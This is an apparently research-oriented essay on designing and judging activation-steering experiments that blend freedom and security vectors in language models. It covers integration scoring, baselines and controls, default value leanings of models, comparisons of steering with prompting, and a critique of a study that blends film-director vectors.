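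The human findings are best used as a source of hypotheses for steering experiments, because equal weights in a blended vector may not act like equally important values in a person. The people in these studies already held both values when they read the question. An equal blend adds only the shared component of the two vectors, which may be little more than political argument, so it doesn't necessarily give the model two goals to reconcile. If equal weights did act like equally important values, integration should peak when the freedom and security vectors have about equal effects, and it should rise as both become stronger.

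### Properties that neither value supplies

Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner's conceptual blending theory suggests a different criterion. A blend starts from two inputs and an abstract structure that fits both, called the generic space. It takes some structure from each input and then develops emergent structure, which neither input had. On this view, an answer about surveillance joins freedom and security if it contains something that follows from neither value alone.

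In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) turn the theory into a test. They give a model two randomly chosen entities and ask it for a generic space, an invented concept, and a list of the concept's properties. Each property has a tag showing whether it comes from the first input, the second, both, or neither. From Adam Smith and bacteria, one model invented a "market colony". Its division of labour comes from Smith, its coordination through local signals comes from both inputs, and its evolving exchange protocols come from neither, so they count as emergent. The concept scores 1 for integration if both inputs contribute something, 2 if they also share a property, and 3 if there is an emergent property as well.

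Under the same procedure, the invented answer that scored 5 above would score 3, the maximum. Its default of privacy comes from freedom, and its permission to read a plotter's messages comes from security. Its aim of protecting people could come from either, since freedom protects them from officials and security protects them from attackers. The requirement that a judge first see evidence comes from neither, because somebody who cared only about freedom would have no reason to let the judge approve the reading, and somebody who cared only about security would have no reason to involve a judge.

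The "neither" tag is too broad by itself. A proposal that the police publish their budget would also follow from neither value, but it wouldn't relate them. One remedy is to remove each value in turn and ask whether the property still has a purpose. The judge's approval loses its purpose in both cases, whereas publishing the budget makes as much sense as before. The tags are also disputable. For example, one of the market colony's emergent properties is that its practices spread contagiously, but contagion seems to come directly from the bacteria.

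Emergent structure can also be nonsense. *The Way We Prompt* (Sato, 2025) treats the concepts in a prompt as inputs to a blend and the model's text as the result. In one of its examples, a prompt that combines the periodic table with tarot cards yields coherent text with no scientific basis. Schapiro and colleagues guard against this by separately judging whether each property is coherent or feasible. For a policy answer, the corresponding check is whether a state could follow the rule.

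Schapiro and colleagues tested 35 language models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra, and found that 43.4% of generic spaces fitted both inputs. Given a valid generic space, the models described a coherent concept 97.1% of the time. These rates probably don't carry over to opposing values. Random pairs such as photosynthesis and bread are hard to blend because it is hard to find anything they share, whereas freedom and security share plenty but are hard to blend because more of one can mean less of the other. A picture of an animal with a lion's mane and a dolphin's tail joins two concepts but involves no such trade-off.

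The reliability of the judging matters more here. A panel of three language models judged the blends, and on items where the panel was unanimous it agreed with human judgment 75% of the time. Suppose that judges of surveillance answers made errors at the same rate, equally often in both directions. If the true share of syntheses is p, the share they report is

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

A true rise from 20% in the baseline output to 60% under the blend would appear as a rise from 35% to 55%. Because automated judging could halve the measured effect, human coders should check at least a sample of the answers.

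### Why one score is not enough

A simpler measure would place each answer on a line from freedom to security, say from 0 to 100. This can detect a pole shift, but its midpoint is ambiguous. An answer that supports both values would score 50, but so would one that discusses the cost of data storage and mentions neither value. An average of 50 can also come entirely from one-sided answers, if half of them argue for each pole.

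Measuring people's political views raises a similar problem. Someone in the middle of a left–right scale may have moderate views on everything, or strong left-wing views on some issues and strong right-wing views on others. Feldman and Johnston (2013) found that a single dimension could not describe political attitudes, even among sophisticated citizens, and they distinguished six ideological types in a national sample of Americans.

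Scoring freedom and security separately fixes part of this problem. Let F and S be ratings from 0 to 10 for how far an answer treats each value as a legitimate consideration. Merely mentioning a value shouldn't count, since an answer that calls privacy a luxury for criminals gives it no weight. The single score can then be written as 50 + 5(S − F). The table compares average scores for five invented sets of answers.

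| Set of answers | Single score | F | S | Integration (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither value appears | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half argue only for freedom, half only for security | 50 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Each gives both values moderate weight, unrelated | 50 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Each gives both values heavy weight, unrelated | 50 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Each gives both values heavy weight and a rule for conflicts | 50 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

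The single score is the same for all five sets. F and S distinguish the answers that ignore both values from those that give both heavy weight. Their averages do not distinguish the one-sided answers from the moderate ones, but the individual ratings do, because the one-sided answers have pairs such as (9, 1) and (1, 9), while the moderate answers are all near (5, 5).

A single score depends only on S − F, which makes it a particularly poor way to measure an equal blend. An equal blend keeps only what the two vectors share, so it is more likely to raise or lower F and S together, and this can leave S − F unchanged.

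Even individual ratings of F and S cannot distinguish the last two sets, because an answer can score high on both without relating the values. The third score, for integration, measures whether the answer relates them. A rubric that rated only how far an answer follows each of several ethical frameworks would not measure this.

Integration can't replace the other two scores, however, because coders score structure whatever the content. An answer that weighs the cost of surveillance software against its accuracy could get a 5 without discussing freedom. An answer should count as a synthesis of freedom and security only if F and S are both above a minimum, integration is 5 or more, and it connects those two values. A single answer must meet all these conditions. The experimenter should fix the minimum before seeing any steered text, because choosing it afterwards can make almost any blend look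 successful.

### Conflicts that may have no synthesis

Some value conflicts may not allow a synthesis, and then anyone answering honestly has to choose between the values. *Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) distinguishes two reasons why people resist comparing values. The comparison may be difficult or unfamiliar, as when nobody has practice in judging how much of one good to give up for another. Or people may believe that making the comparison at all damages one of the values, which the paper calls constitutive incommensurability. For example, putting a price on a friendship suggests that one was never really a friend.

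Fiske and Tetlock trace the second kind of resistance to four ways of organising social relationships: sharing within a group, ranking by authority, keeping things equal, and exchange at a price. People make tradeoffs fairly easily within any one of these, but according to the theory, no higher rule settles conflicts between them. Someone who thinks of private conversation as part of being a free citizen may therefore be offended by the question of how many messages the state may read for each attack it prevents. A criterion that rewards weighing the two values against each other would seem to count against this person's answer.

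The objection is right that synthesis and quality are different. Suedfeld and colleagues insist that complexity has no fixed relation to moral or practical merit. In the 1850s, American abolitionists demanded an end to slavery even if it meant civil war, and their reasoning was less complex than that of moderates who opposed slavery but also wanted to save the Union. Most people today think the abolitionists were right. A developer who trained or steered a model to maximise integration scores would push it toward compromise on questions where compromise is wrong.

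An answer can choose one value and still be a synthesis. One example is "The state must never read private messages. Some attacks will succeed that it could have stopped, but people under constant watch can no longer oppose their government." This answer recognises the claim of security, ranks freedom above it in every case, and explains why. It doesn't put the two on a common scale, and a coder could reasonably give it a 5. If the baseline output was neutral, the answer is also a pole shift toward freedom. A blend can therefore both produce a synthesis and favour one value, which is another reason to report the three scores separately.

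Fiske and Tetlock similarly want people in such disputes to think about the rules and boundary conditions for applying each kind of relationship. An answer can state such a boundary without setting an exchange rate between the values. They also describe how policymakers escape blame by concealing tradeoffs, delaying them or passing them to somebody else. "We must find the right balance between liberty and safety" is an answer of that sort, because it sounds integrated but leaves open when either value should give way. A simple check is to give a reader the answer and a new case, such as a journalist who has been in contact with a suspect, and ask what the answer implies for that case.

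### Integrated wording and integrated computation

A model might also write an integrated answer without having weighed the two values. Research on people raises the same doubt. Most of it assumes that complex language reflects complex thought, but speakers may choose the level of complexity that will impress their audience. Suedfeld and colleagues describe attempts to separate the two explanations by comparing leaders' private and public documents. Two studies found the difference we would expect if leaders were trying to impress their audience, and three did not. Even private papers are imperfect evidence, because an eminent person may write a diary with future readers in mind.

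There is a more specific reason for doubt with language models, because a property can be absent from both inputs and still be an obvious thing for a model to write. Warrants and judges, for example, are common in writing about surveillance. In the experiments by Schapiro and colleagues, 94.7% of the concepts that models invented by blending shared at least one property with another model's concept for the same pair, and 37.3% shared at least two.

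Balanced wording may be enough for a developer who only wants balanced answers, but a researcher who wants to claim that the model weighed freedom against security needs more evidence. One simple test is to change the facts. If the steered model writes that the police need a judge's approval, the experimenter can use the same blended vector and ask for verdicts on two cases, one with approval and one without. If the condition governs the model's answers, the verdicts should differ. The experimenter can then vary the strength of the evidence and the size of the threat. The experimenter must also test the unsteered model on the same cases, because if its verdicts change in the same way, the blend has added nothing. Sato proposes a related procedure for prompts, in which the experimenter removes or replaces one concept and observes what changes.

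Passing this test would show that the stated condition affects the verdict, but not that the model represents freedom and security separately, since a learned association between warrants and permission would also be enough to pass it. Testing for separate representations would require a second intervention at a layer after the blend, such as removing the activations' component along the freedom vector. If the steered model's answer then still allowed the police to read the messages but no longer required a judge's approval, this would be some evidence that the two values had contributed separately to the original answer.

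## What does the model say without the blended vector?

A synthesis counts as an effect of the blend only if the same model produces syntheses less often without steering. Suppose an experimenter adds (v_F + v_S)/2, asks whether the state may read private messages, and gets the answer that police need a warrant and that privacy should otherwise take priority. If the unsteered model gives much the same answer nine times out of ten, the blend has had no visible effect. Likewise, if the unsteered model already favours security, a steered answer that favours security is no evidence that v_S had more effect than v_F, because the blend may not have changed that preference. Sahoo and Shenk's film-director study has no unsteered condition, so its readers cannot make this comparison.

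The baseline also limits how much a blend can add. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringControl*, take this limit into account when they compare steering methods. For each behaviour they compute

(y_steered − y_baseline)/(1 − y_baseline)

where y is the share of good answers. If y is the share of syntheses, a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, and so does a rise from 80% to 90%. If every baseline answer is a synthesis, the score is undefined and no blend could show a benefit.

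It therefore makes sense to drop prompts to which the unsteered model nearly always gives a synthesis. The experimenter should choose the prompts from one batch of unsteered answers and use a fresh batch for the comparison. Otherwise, some prompts will be kept because they happened to get few syntheses in the first batch. They will tend to get more in the steered answers even if the blend has no effect, and the increase will be wrongly attributed to the blend.

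### How models answer value conflicts by default

For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values. They had language models write user requests in which the two values in a pair compete. In one request, a user wants a paragraph, without caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value in a request, Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 for extreme opposition to 6 for extreme support. The researchers scored every answer by matching it to a point on that scale.

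Of some 300,000 requests, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 produced substantial divergence across most of them. One model's baseline therefore does not reliably predict another's. Claude models tended to express ethical responsibility, Gemini models tended to express emotional depth, and Grok and OpenAI's models tended to express efficiency. These contrasts probably overstate the differences in ordinary use, because the researchers counted values only in requests with high disagreement and asked Claude 4 Opus to identify the values that distinguished each answer.

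A developer's neutrality policy doesn't guarantee a neutral baseline either. Under OpenAI's published specification, its models should take an objective point of view. But when a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one answer from an OpenAI model stressed social equity and another stressed the market.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, comes closer to freedom and security. It starts from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which opposes self-direction (independent thought and action) to security (the safety and stability of society, relationships and oneself). A government plan to monitor all data to prevent terrorism would set the two against each other.

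Ten models read scenarios of this kind and wrote what the people involved should do and why. For each of the two competing values, GPT-4o rated from 1 to 6 how closely the answer resembled one from a person guided by that value. The researchers subtracted each model's overall average from its ratings, so a score of zero is average for that model.

| Model | Self-direction | Security | Difference |
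|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.13 | 1.98 | +0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.38 | 2.10 | +0.72 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1.31 | 1.46 | +0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.26 | 1.75 | +0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.40 | 1.89 | +0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.20 | 1.85 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.38 | 1.84 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.59 | 1.49 | −0.10 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 1.28 | 2.08 | +0.80 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 1.04 | 2.06 | +1.02 |

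Security scored higher than self-direction in nine of the ten models, though only slightly in Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Self-direction scored higher in Qwen3-Max, but a separate ranking in the same study puts security third and self-direction fourth for that model, so the difference is probably too small to interpret.

The table doesn't show that models favour security over self-direction when the two conflict directly. Security's average covers its conflicts with self-direction and with stimulation (the pursuit of excitement and novelty), which scored below average in every model. Self-direction's average covers conflicts with security, conformity and tradition, which all scored higher than stimulation, so security had weaker competition in half of its scenarios. Only three scenarios, each in five versions, set self-direction against security, and the published scores pool those 15 answers per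 model with the rest.

All ten models in the table scored above their own average on both values. Answers that endorse both values would produce this result, but so could a mixture of one-sided answers. Neither study counts how often models present both sides or relate them to each other.

Neither study used steering vectors. The closest steering experiments blended other pairs, such as left-leaning and right-leaning politics, rather than freedom and security. Any estimate of what that last blend would do has to combine evidence about the default behaviour of one set of models with evidence about steering in another.

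An experimenter also can't safely look up which value a model favours, so the baseline has to come from the exact model being steered. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* turned the data from the study of 3,307 values into a ranking for each model, and found that the rankings only sometimes predicted behaviour on other questions. Even two versions of one model can differ. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When the prompt required an immediate choice, the priority of universalism, or concern for all people and for nature, fell by 1.87 in the untuned version and rose by 0.07 in the tuned one.

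### How wording changes the baseline

A model's lean also depends on how the experimenter asks. In one condition of the same study, the model had sole charge of a crisis and had to make a binding choice without compromising. All ten models gave security higher priority than they did under the ordinary question, with increases ranging from 0.07 in GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.29 in Qwen3-Max. In another condition, the models discussed the criticism that a given value hinders social progress. All ten still treated self-direction neutrally or favourably on average, but only five treated security that way. The same models could therefore seem more committed to security in the crisis condition and to freedom when discussing criticism.

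A steering experiment should therefore use several wordings and run every condition on all of them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote a fairly neutral version of each request and two versions from users who each strongly favour one of the values. For surveillance, the three users might be a student asking a plain question, a survivor of an attack, and someone whose messages the police once read by mistake. If the blend brings the answers to the three users closer together, it may be making the answers more balanced. If the effect appears with only one user, it probably depends on that user's wording.

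Assigned roles show how far the scores can move in each direction. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues had each model argue as a person on one side of the conflict and then as a person on the other. On average over the ten models, arguing for security raised the security score by 0.45 above the ordinary answer, and arguing for the opposing value lowered it by 1.13. For self-direction, the rise was 0.55 and the fall was 1.63. Both values score high by default, so they have more room to fall than to rise. A blend that disrupts the text in general might therefore lower both scores, which could be mistaken for an effect on the values themselves.

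Models with similar default scores can also differ in how easily those scores change. In the role opposed to security, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's security score fell from 1.75 to −0.35, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell only from 1.98 to 1.65. Models could differ in the same way in their response to a vector, in which case a weak effect in one model would be little evidence of a weak effect in another.

### The comparisons a test needs

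Comparing the blend with the unsteered model shows what the blend changes, but not why. Any sufficiently large vector may alter the text, so the experimenter also needs random vectors of the same length as the blend. One random vector is not enough, because it could be unusually harmless or harmful. If the blend were no more likely than a random vector to produce syntheses, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing more than each of 19 random vectors.

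Random directions may still be too weak a control, since many of them have little effect on the output. For a stricter control, the experimenter shuffles the texts used for the blend together with the neutral texts, splits the mixture into two groups at random, and subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. The resulting vector, rescaled to the blended vector's length, has no intended meaning but still lies among directions in which real texts vary.

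Steering with v_F and v_S separately tests whether the blend's effect requires both vectors. If v_F alone produces as many syntheses as the blend, v_S has added nothing. The separate runs also show whether each vector has the effect it is named for. If v_F doesn't change the weight on freedom, we can't use it to study how freedom and security combine.

The blend should be tested at several weights and strengths. Suppose the freedom vector moves the lean 6 points toward freedom, and the security vector moves it 1 point toward security. If the effects add linearly, a blend with weight α on freedom and 1 − α on security leaves the lean unchanged when 6α = 1 − α, so α = 1/7. An equal blend would favour freedom, so a claim about balance should rest on weights near 1/7. Several strengths are necessary because a single setting may be too weak to have any effect or strong enough to damage the model's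 language.

The experimenter can test whether the effect is specific to freedom and security by building a vector for talk about values in general. Its texts might argue about honesty and loyalty, or tradition and innovation, and the neutral texts should be the same as for the blend. If this vector produces as many conditional answers on surveillance as the blend does, the blend has probably made the model more argumentative or reflective, without drawing on these two values specifically.

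The last comparison is with an instruction in the prompt, such as "Weigh freedom against security, and say when each should give way." It shows how many syntheses the model can write when a user asks for them. If the instruction does much better than the blend, a developer has little reason to use the blend, though a researcher may still learn from how it works. If even the instruction produces few syntheses, the model may lack the ability to write them, and the blend's failure would be weak evidence about steering.

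An instruction alone can change which value a model puts first. In a further test, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as a person governed by a single supreme principle, naming one of the ten values each time. The named value became the top priority in all 20 cases, even when it was power or hedonism, which had ranked near the bottom before.

### What each explanation predicts

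All numbers in the table below are invented. The first number in each cell is the average lean, S − F, where S and F are ratings from 0 to 10 of the weight an answer gives to security and to freedom. A positive lean means that the answers give more weight to security on average. The second number is the share of answers that are syntheses.

| Explanation | Baseline | Freedom vector | Security vector | Equal blend | General value vector | Random vector |
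|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vectors work but cancel | +1, 40% | −2, 40% | +4, 40% | +1, 40% | +1, 40% | +1, 40% |
| The vectors have no effect | +1, 40% | +1, 40% | +1, 40% | +1, 40% | +1, 40% | +1, 40% |
| The model already favours security | +4, 20% | +1, 20% | +7, 20% | +4, 20% | +4, 20% | +4, 20% |
| The freedom vector is stronger | +1, 40% | −5, 30% | +2, 40% | −1.5, 35% | +1, 40% | +1, 40% |
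| Any talk of values encourages synthesis | +1, 40% | −1, 55% | +3, 55% | +1, 55% | +1, 55% | +1, 40% |
| Any large vector damages the text | +1, 40% | 0, 15% | 0, 15% | 0, 15% | 0, 15% | 0, 15% |
| Freedom and security interact | +1, 40% | −2, 45% | +4, 45% | +1, 75% | +1, 50% | +1, 40% |

An experimenter who looked only at the equal blend would misread several rows. When the vectors cancel or have no effect, the steered answers look fairly balanced and 40% of them are syntheses, but the same is true of the unsteered answers. When the model already favours security, the blend appears to favour security too, but the single vectors in that row are equally strong and the unsteered answers already have the lean of +4.

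A rise in syntheses isn't enough either. If any talk of values encourages synthesis, the blend, each vector alone and the general value vector all raise the share from 40% to 55%. The blend does much better than all the alternatives only in the last row. That result would justify the further checks for interaction, such as running each vector at half strength.

In real results, two explanations can hold at once. A model might favour security by default and also respond more strongly to the freedom vector. The blend would then move its answers to the middle, and they would look balanced because of a pole shift toward freedom. In a model that favours freedom by default, the same shift would make the answers lean toward freedom.

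### Prompting compared with steering

AxBench (Wu et al., 2025), the best-known comparison of steering and prompting, covers 500 concepts. Prompting was better than every steering method tested at getting two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, to express the requested concept. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, came second.

A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so an unsteered answer that never mentions the concept scores zero. This scoring suits a concept that would rarely come up by itself, but it suits freedom and security less well because an unsteered answer about surveillance may mention both and score well.

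AxBench's concepts are another reason for caution. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that they come from sparse autoencoder features and are often very specific, and that AxBench samples its prompts without designing them to test particular concepts. AxBench's ranking of methods is evidence about adding a topic or style to a text. It may not hold for relating two values or, more narrowly, for comparing prompts with vectors for rival ethical frameworks.

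In later work, trained vectors have substantially narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which proposes steering that imitates the effect of a prompt, identifies settings where steering did better than prompting. The paper also shows why even an arbitrary requirement needs a baseline. In one set of tests, answers met the formatting requirements between 7% and 12% of the time with neither steering nor an instruction.

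*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines after all. It chooses the best of 20 steering strengths separately for each feature, while a prompt has no such setting. This is reasonable if a user would also tune the strength, but it can make steering look better than it is. Even if all 20 strengths were equally good, the highest average score would exceed the true value by up to about 1.9 standard errors. Scoring the chosen strength on fresh instructions removes this bias. The same bias and remedy apply when someone tries many weights and strengths for a blend and reports the combination with the most syntheses.

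Quality requirements can also change how steering methods compare. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) rescored AxBench, counting only results whose fluency and instruction-following passed a minimum. The methods with the strongest steering effects lost the most. Raising the minimum from 1.0 to 1.5 shrank a gap between methods, measured as improvement over the unsteered model, from 186 percentage points to 46.

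One weaker method's score rose from 96% to 119% when the minimum became stricter, but only because the stricter minimum excluded concepts that the method handled poorly. An experimenter who discards incoherent answers from a blend could make the same mistake. If steering makes the answers to difficult prompts incoherent, the remaining answers will be to easy prompts, for which the unsteered model might have written a synthesis anyway. Counting incoherent answers as failures avoids this problem. Removing the same prompts from every condition also avoids it, though the result then applies only to the prompts that remain.

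Most of this work is about whether steering produces the intended concept and how much it reduces fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes existing evaluations as fragmented across methods and kinds of side effect. The published rankings can't show how steering compares with prompting for a blend of values, so the experimenter will have to compare the two on the same model and the same questions.

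### Sampling and scoring

A model usually picks tokens with some randomness, so one steered and one unsteered answer per prompt can differ by chance. Smaller effects take more answers to detect. If the blend raises the share of syntheses from 40% to 75%, about 30 independent answers per condition give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. A rise from 40% to 50% requires about 385 per condition for the same chance of detection.

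Answers to the same prompt are not fully independent, however. Let ρ be the correlation between two answers to one prompt. For estimating the average over prompts, n answers with m per prompt are worth about

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, 390 answers from 13 prompts are worth about 40, whereas 390 answers from 130 prompts are worth about 240. More prompts are therefore a better use of the budget than many repetitions of a few. Using the same prompts in every condition also helps, since it removes differences in difficulty from the comparison.

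Zhang, Xiao and colleagues generated five versions of each scenario and one answer to each version, at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls the randomness of token choice, and at 0.1 a model tends to repeat nearly the same answer. Their design covers variation in the scenario's wording better than variation between answers to the same prompt. Testing a blended vector at a temperature closer to ordinary use would show whether steering makes synthesis more frequent or only changes the most likely answer.

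Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which condition produced them. The experimenter can remove the labels, shuffle all the answers together, and have the same people or the same judge model score every condition. Scorers may still recognize steered text by its repetition or odd phrasing, so the experimenter can ask them to guess which answers were steered. If they guess well, the scoring wasn't really blind. Longer answers have more room for qualifications and exceptions, so the experimenter should also check whether the blend still produces more syntheses among answers of similar length.

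Judge models need a rubric for each question. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that asking directly for numbers often gave inconsistent scores, so they first had a model write the range of possible answers. Even with detailed rules, judges can disagree. When three models checked 5,000 answers against OpenAI's specification, one flagged 48% as problematic and another 36%, and each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. If one judge scored the baseline and another scored the blend, a 12-point gap could appear without any steering effect.

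Agreement is higher for simpler ratings, though far from perfect. In the study of Schwartz's values, GPT-4o's ratings of how strongly an answer reflected a value correlated at 0.75 with human ratings, and the human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.76. This supports using a judge model to rate how much weight an answer gives to freedom or security, but not to rate integration, which is harder to score and which those raters did not assess.

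### When nothing changes

If the blend makes no measurable difference, the two vectors may have cancelled, or they may have failed individually. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to examine steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality, because earlier work had found that steering succeeded on some of these sets and failed on others. Within a single set, the effect also varied from question to question and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

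The mean change can be zero even when the blended vector has a strong effect. For example, the vector might raise the share of answers that join the two values by 20 points on half the prompts and lower it by 20 points on the other half. Detecting this takes enough answers per prompt to distinguish each prompt's change from noise.

Two measurements can help identify an unreliable vector before any steering. In those 36 sets, steering worked more reliably when the differences for individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the final vector. The proposed explanation is that a single straight direction approximates some behaviours poorly.

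However, these measurements can't show that a vector works. The evidence comes from two-choice questions. In open-ended text, *What Can We Actually Steer?* found almost no relation between separation and the strength of the effect. The direct test is still to steer with v_F and v_S separately and check whether each shifts the answers as intended.

Rebuilding the vectors with different prompts is worth trying but may not help. The work on the 36 sets compared seven templates for the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. If security is hard to steer in a given model, a new template will probably not change that. But a blend's shared component depends on the directions of both vectors, so two templates that work equally well for single values might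 leave different remainders after averaging. The experimenter should therefore repeat the blend with at least two templates before concluding that nothing survives.

A poor choice of layer or strength can also make a working vector appear to have no effect. Siu and colleagues compared five steering methods on two models and found that success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour. For every method, they searched for the best layer between a quarter and four-fifths of the way through the network. They chose the settings on one set of questions and measured the effect on another. A fair test of a blend would run the same search for every vector in the comparison, since tuning only the blend would give it an advantage over the controls.

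A null result for the blend is informative when the single vectors work. Suppose v_F and v_S each move the lean by 3 points in the intended direction, on the same prompts and at the same layer, and the blend's effect on syntheses has a 95% confidence interval from −4 to +5 percentage points. The experimenter can then rule out a large benefit from averaging these two vectors in that model. If neither single vector moves the lean, the same interval shows only that adding the blend had little effect on syntheses, and the question about freedom and security remains untested.

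## What happened when two opposing vectors were mixed step by step?

In a June 2026 workshop paper, Sahoo and Shenk moved in steps between two film-director vectors that they regard as opposites. They conclude that one director dominates the mixture and that mixing creates moral complexity that neither director produces alone. Their data support neither conclusion well, but the design is useful, and a little more data would make it much more informative.

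### The mixtures

In the study, Steven Spielberg represents optimism and redemption, and Martin Scorsese represents darkness and moral ambiguity. Each director has 100 passages, 20 on each of five films. Spielberg's films are *E.T.*, *Jurassic Park*, *Close Encounters*, *Saving Private Ryan* and the redemptive parts of *Schindler's List*. Scorsese's are *Goodfellas*, *Taxi Driver*, *The Departed*, *Raging Bull* and *Casino*. The passages are plot synopses, screenplay excerpts and academic film analysis. They average about 130 tokens in both directors' sets and in the neutral set, so length should not distinguish the directors.

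The vectors probably encode subject matter, such as aliens and gangsters, along with moral tone, because three of the Spielberg films are science fiction and three of the Scorsese films are about organised crime. The two vectors are also less opposed than you would expect from the directors' reputations. Their cosine is 0.29, so the shared component accounts for about 65% of each vector's squared length. Sahoo and Shenk suggest that this component reflects violence, moral struggle and human ambition. That is plausible, but it would also include anything else that distinguishes these films from the neutral passages.

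With both vectors scaled to length one, the mixture is

v_α = (1 − α)v_Spielberg + αv_Scorsese

where α is the weight on Scorsese. Sahoo and Shenk used five weights (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and four steering strengths (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2), and added the mixture at layers 20 to 38. For each of the 20 combinations they generated 50 texts of up to 200 tokens, which makes 1,000 texts in all.

The paper doesn't make clear which model wrote the texts. It describes a transformer with 14 billion parameters and 40 layers, and cites Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). But the 14-billion-parameter model in that report has 48 layers. The one in Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has 40, so the experiment may have used Qwen3, with the wrong report cited. Anyone adding the missing baseline would need to know which model it was, because default styles differ between models.

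### Does Spielberg dominate?

The case that the Spielberg vector dominates rests on the classifier that assigned the equal mixtures to Spielberg. Its probability for Spielberg was still 0.97 when three-quarters of the weight was on Scorsese, and fell to 0.49 only when all of it was. Sahoo and Shenk infer that the Spielberg vector suppresses the Scorsese vector across most of the range of mixtures.

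However, two vectors of exactly equal strength could produce the same scores. Probabilities close to 1 hide large differences, so it helps to convert them to log-odds. A probability of 0.97 is a log-odds of about 3.5, and 0.49 is about zero. As Bigelow and colleagues found for personas, steering tends to shift log-odds roughly in proportion to its strength. Suppose that the classifier gives unsteered text a log-odds of 7 in favour of Spielberg, and that each vector at full weight moves this by 7 toward its own director. Then

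log-odds of Spielberg = 7 + 7(1 − α) − 7α = 14(1 − α)

| Weight on Scorsese, α | Reported probability of Spielberg | Log-odds if the vectors are equally strong | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1.0 | 14 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | about 1.0 | 10.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | about 1.0 | 7 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.50 |

The close match is not strong evidence that the vectors are equally strong. Only two of the five reported scores are far enough from 1 to constrain the calculation, which has two adjustable numbers, the baseline and the size of the effect. But the match does show that the scores can be explained without one vector dominating the other. In this calculation, Spielberg's entire apparent advantage comes from the baseline of 7, and the equal mixture doesn't change the classifier's output.

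Such a baseline could arise because the model's ordinary fiction resembles Spielberg's films, or because the classifier favours Spielberg when a text doesn't clearly match either director. Scoring some unsteered texts would reveal the baseline, and scoring new human-written passages about both directors' films would help show whether the classifier is biased. For the first check, one run at strength zero would have added only 50 texts to the 1,000. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes such a run as a control in its steering experiment.

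Research on model-written stories gives some reason to expect the model's ordinary fiction to lean toward Spielberg. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) cites work in which model-written stories were consistently more positive and less intense than human ones. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that models favoured positive relationships between characters in a corpus of science fiction. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) found that models were more likely than human writers to give characters a definite conclusion. None of these studies compared stories with Spielberg's films, but a classifier choosing between a redemptive director and a morally ambiguous one could easily assign such stories to the redemptive one.

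The default style would matter even more if the steering was weak. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) notes that a steering strength is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the activations it acts on. In the vision-language model that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) examines, activations at layers 22 to 24 have average lengths of roughly 244 to 391. Sahoo and Shenk added vectors of length 2 at most, which would change such an activation by less than 1%.

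Their model may have shorter activations, and they added the mixture at 19 successive layers. If the vectors pointed the same way at every layer, the additions could add up to a length of 38 at the highest strength. They also report that high strength damaged fluency, which suggests that the strongest settings had a real effect. At strength 0.5 the total length is at most 9.5, so those texts are probably the closest the study has to a baseline. If the classifier assigned even the pure Scorsese texts at that strength to Spielberg, and did so less often as the strength rose, the default style or classifier bias would explain the result better than competition between the vectors.

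### Can training explain the result?

Sahoo and Shenk attribute Spielberg's dominance to the model's pretraining data and to alignment training, in which developers use human ratings to make a model more helpful and less harmful. They think both have entrenched optimistic content more deeply than dark content. They find this reassuring for safety, because steering a model toward undesirable content would take a much larger push than steering it toward benign content.

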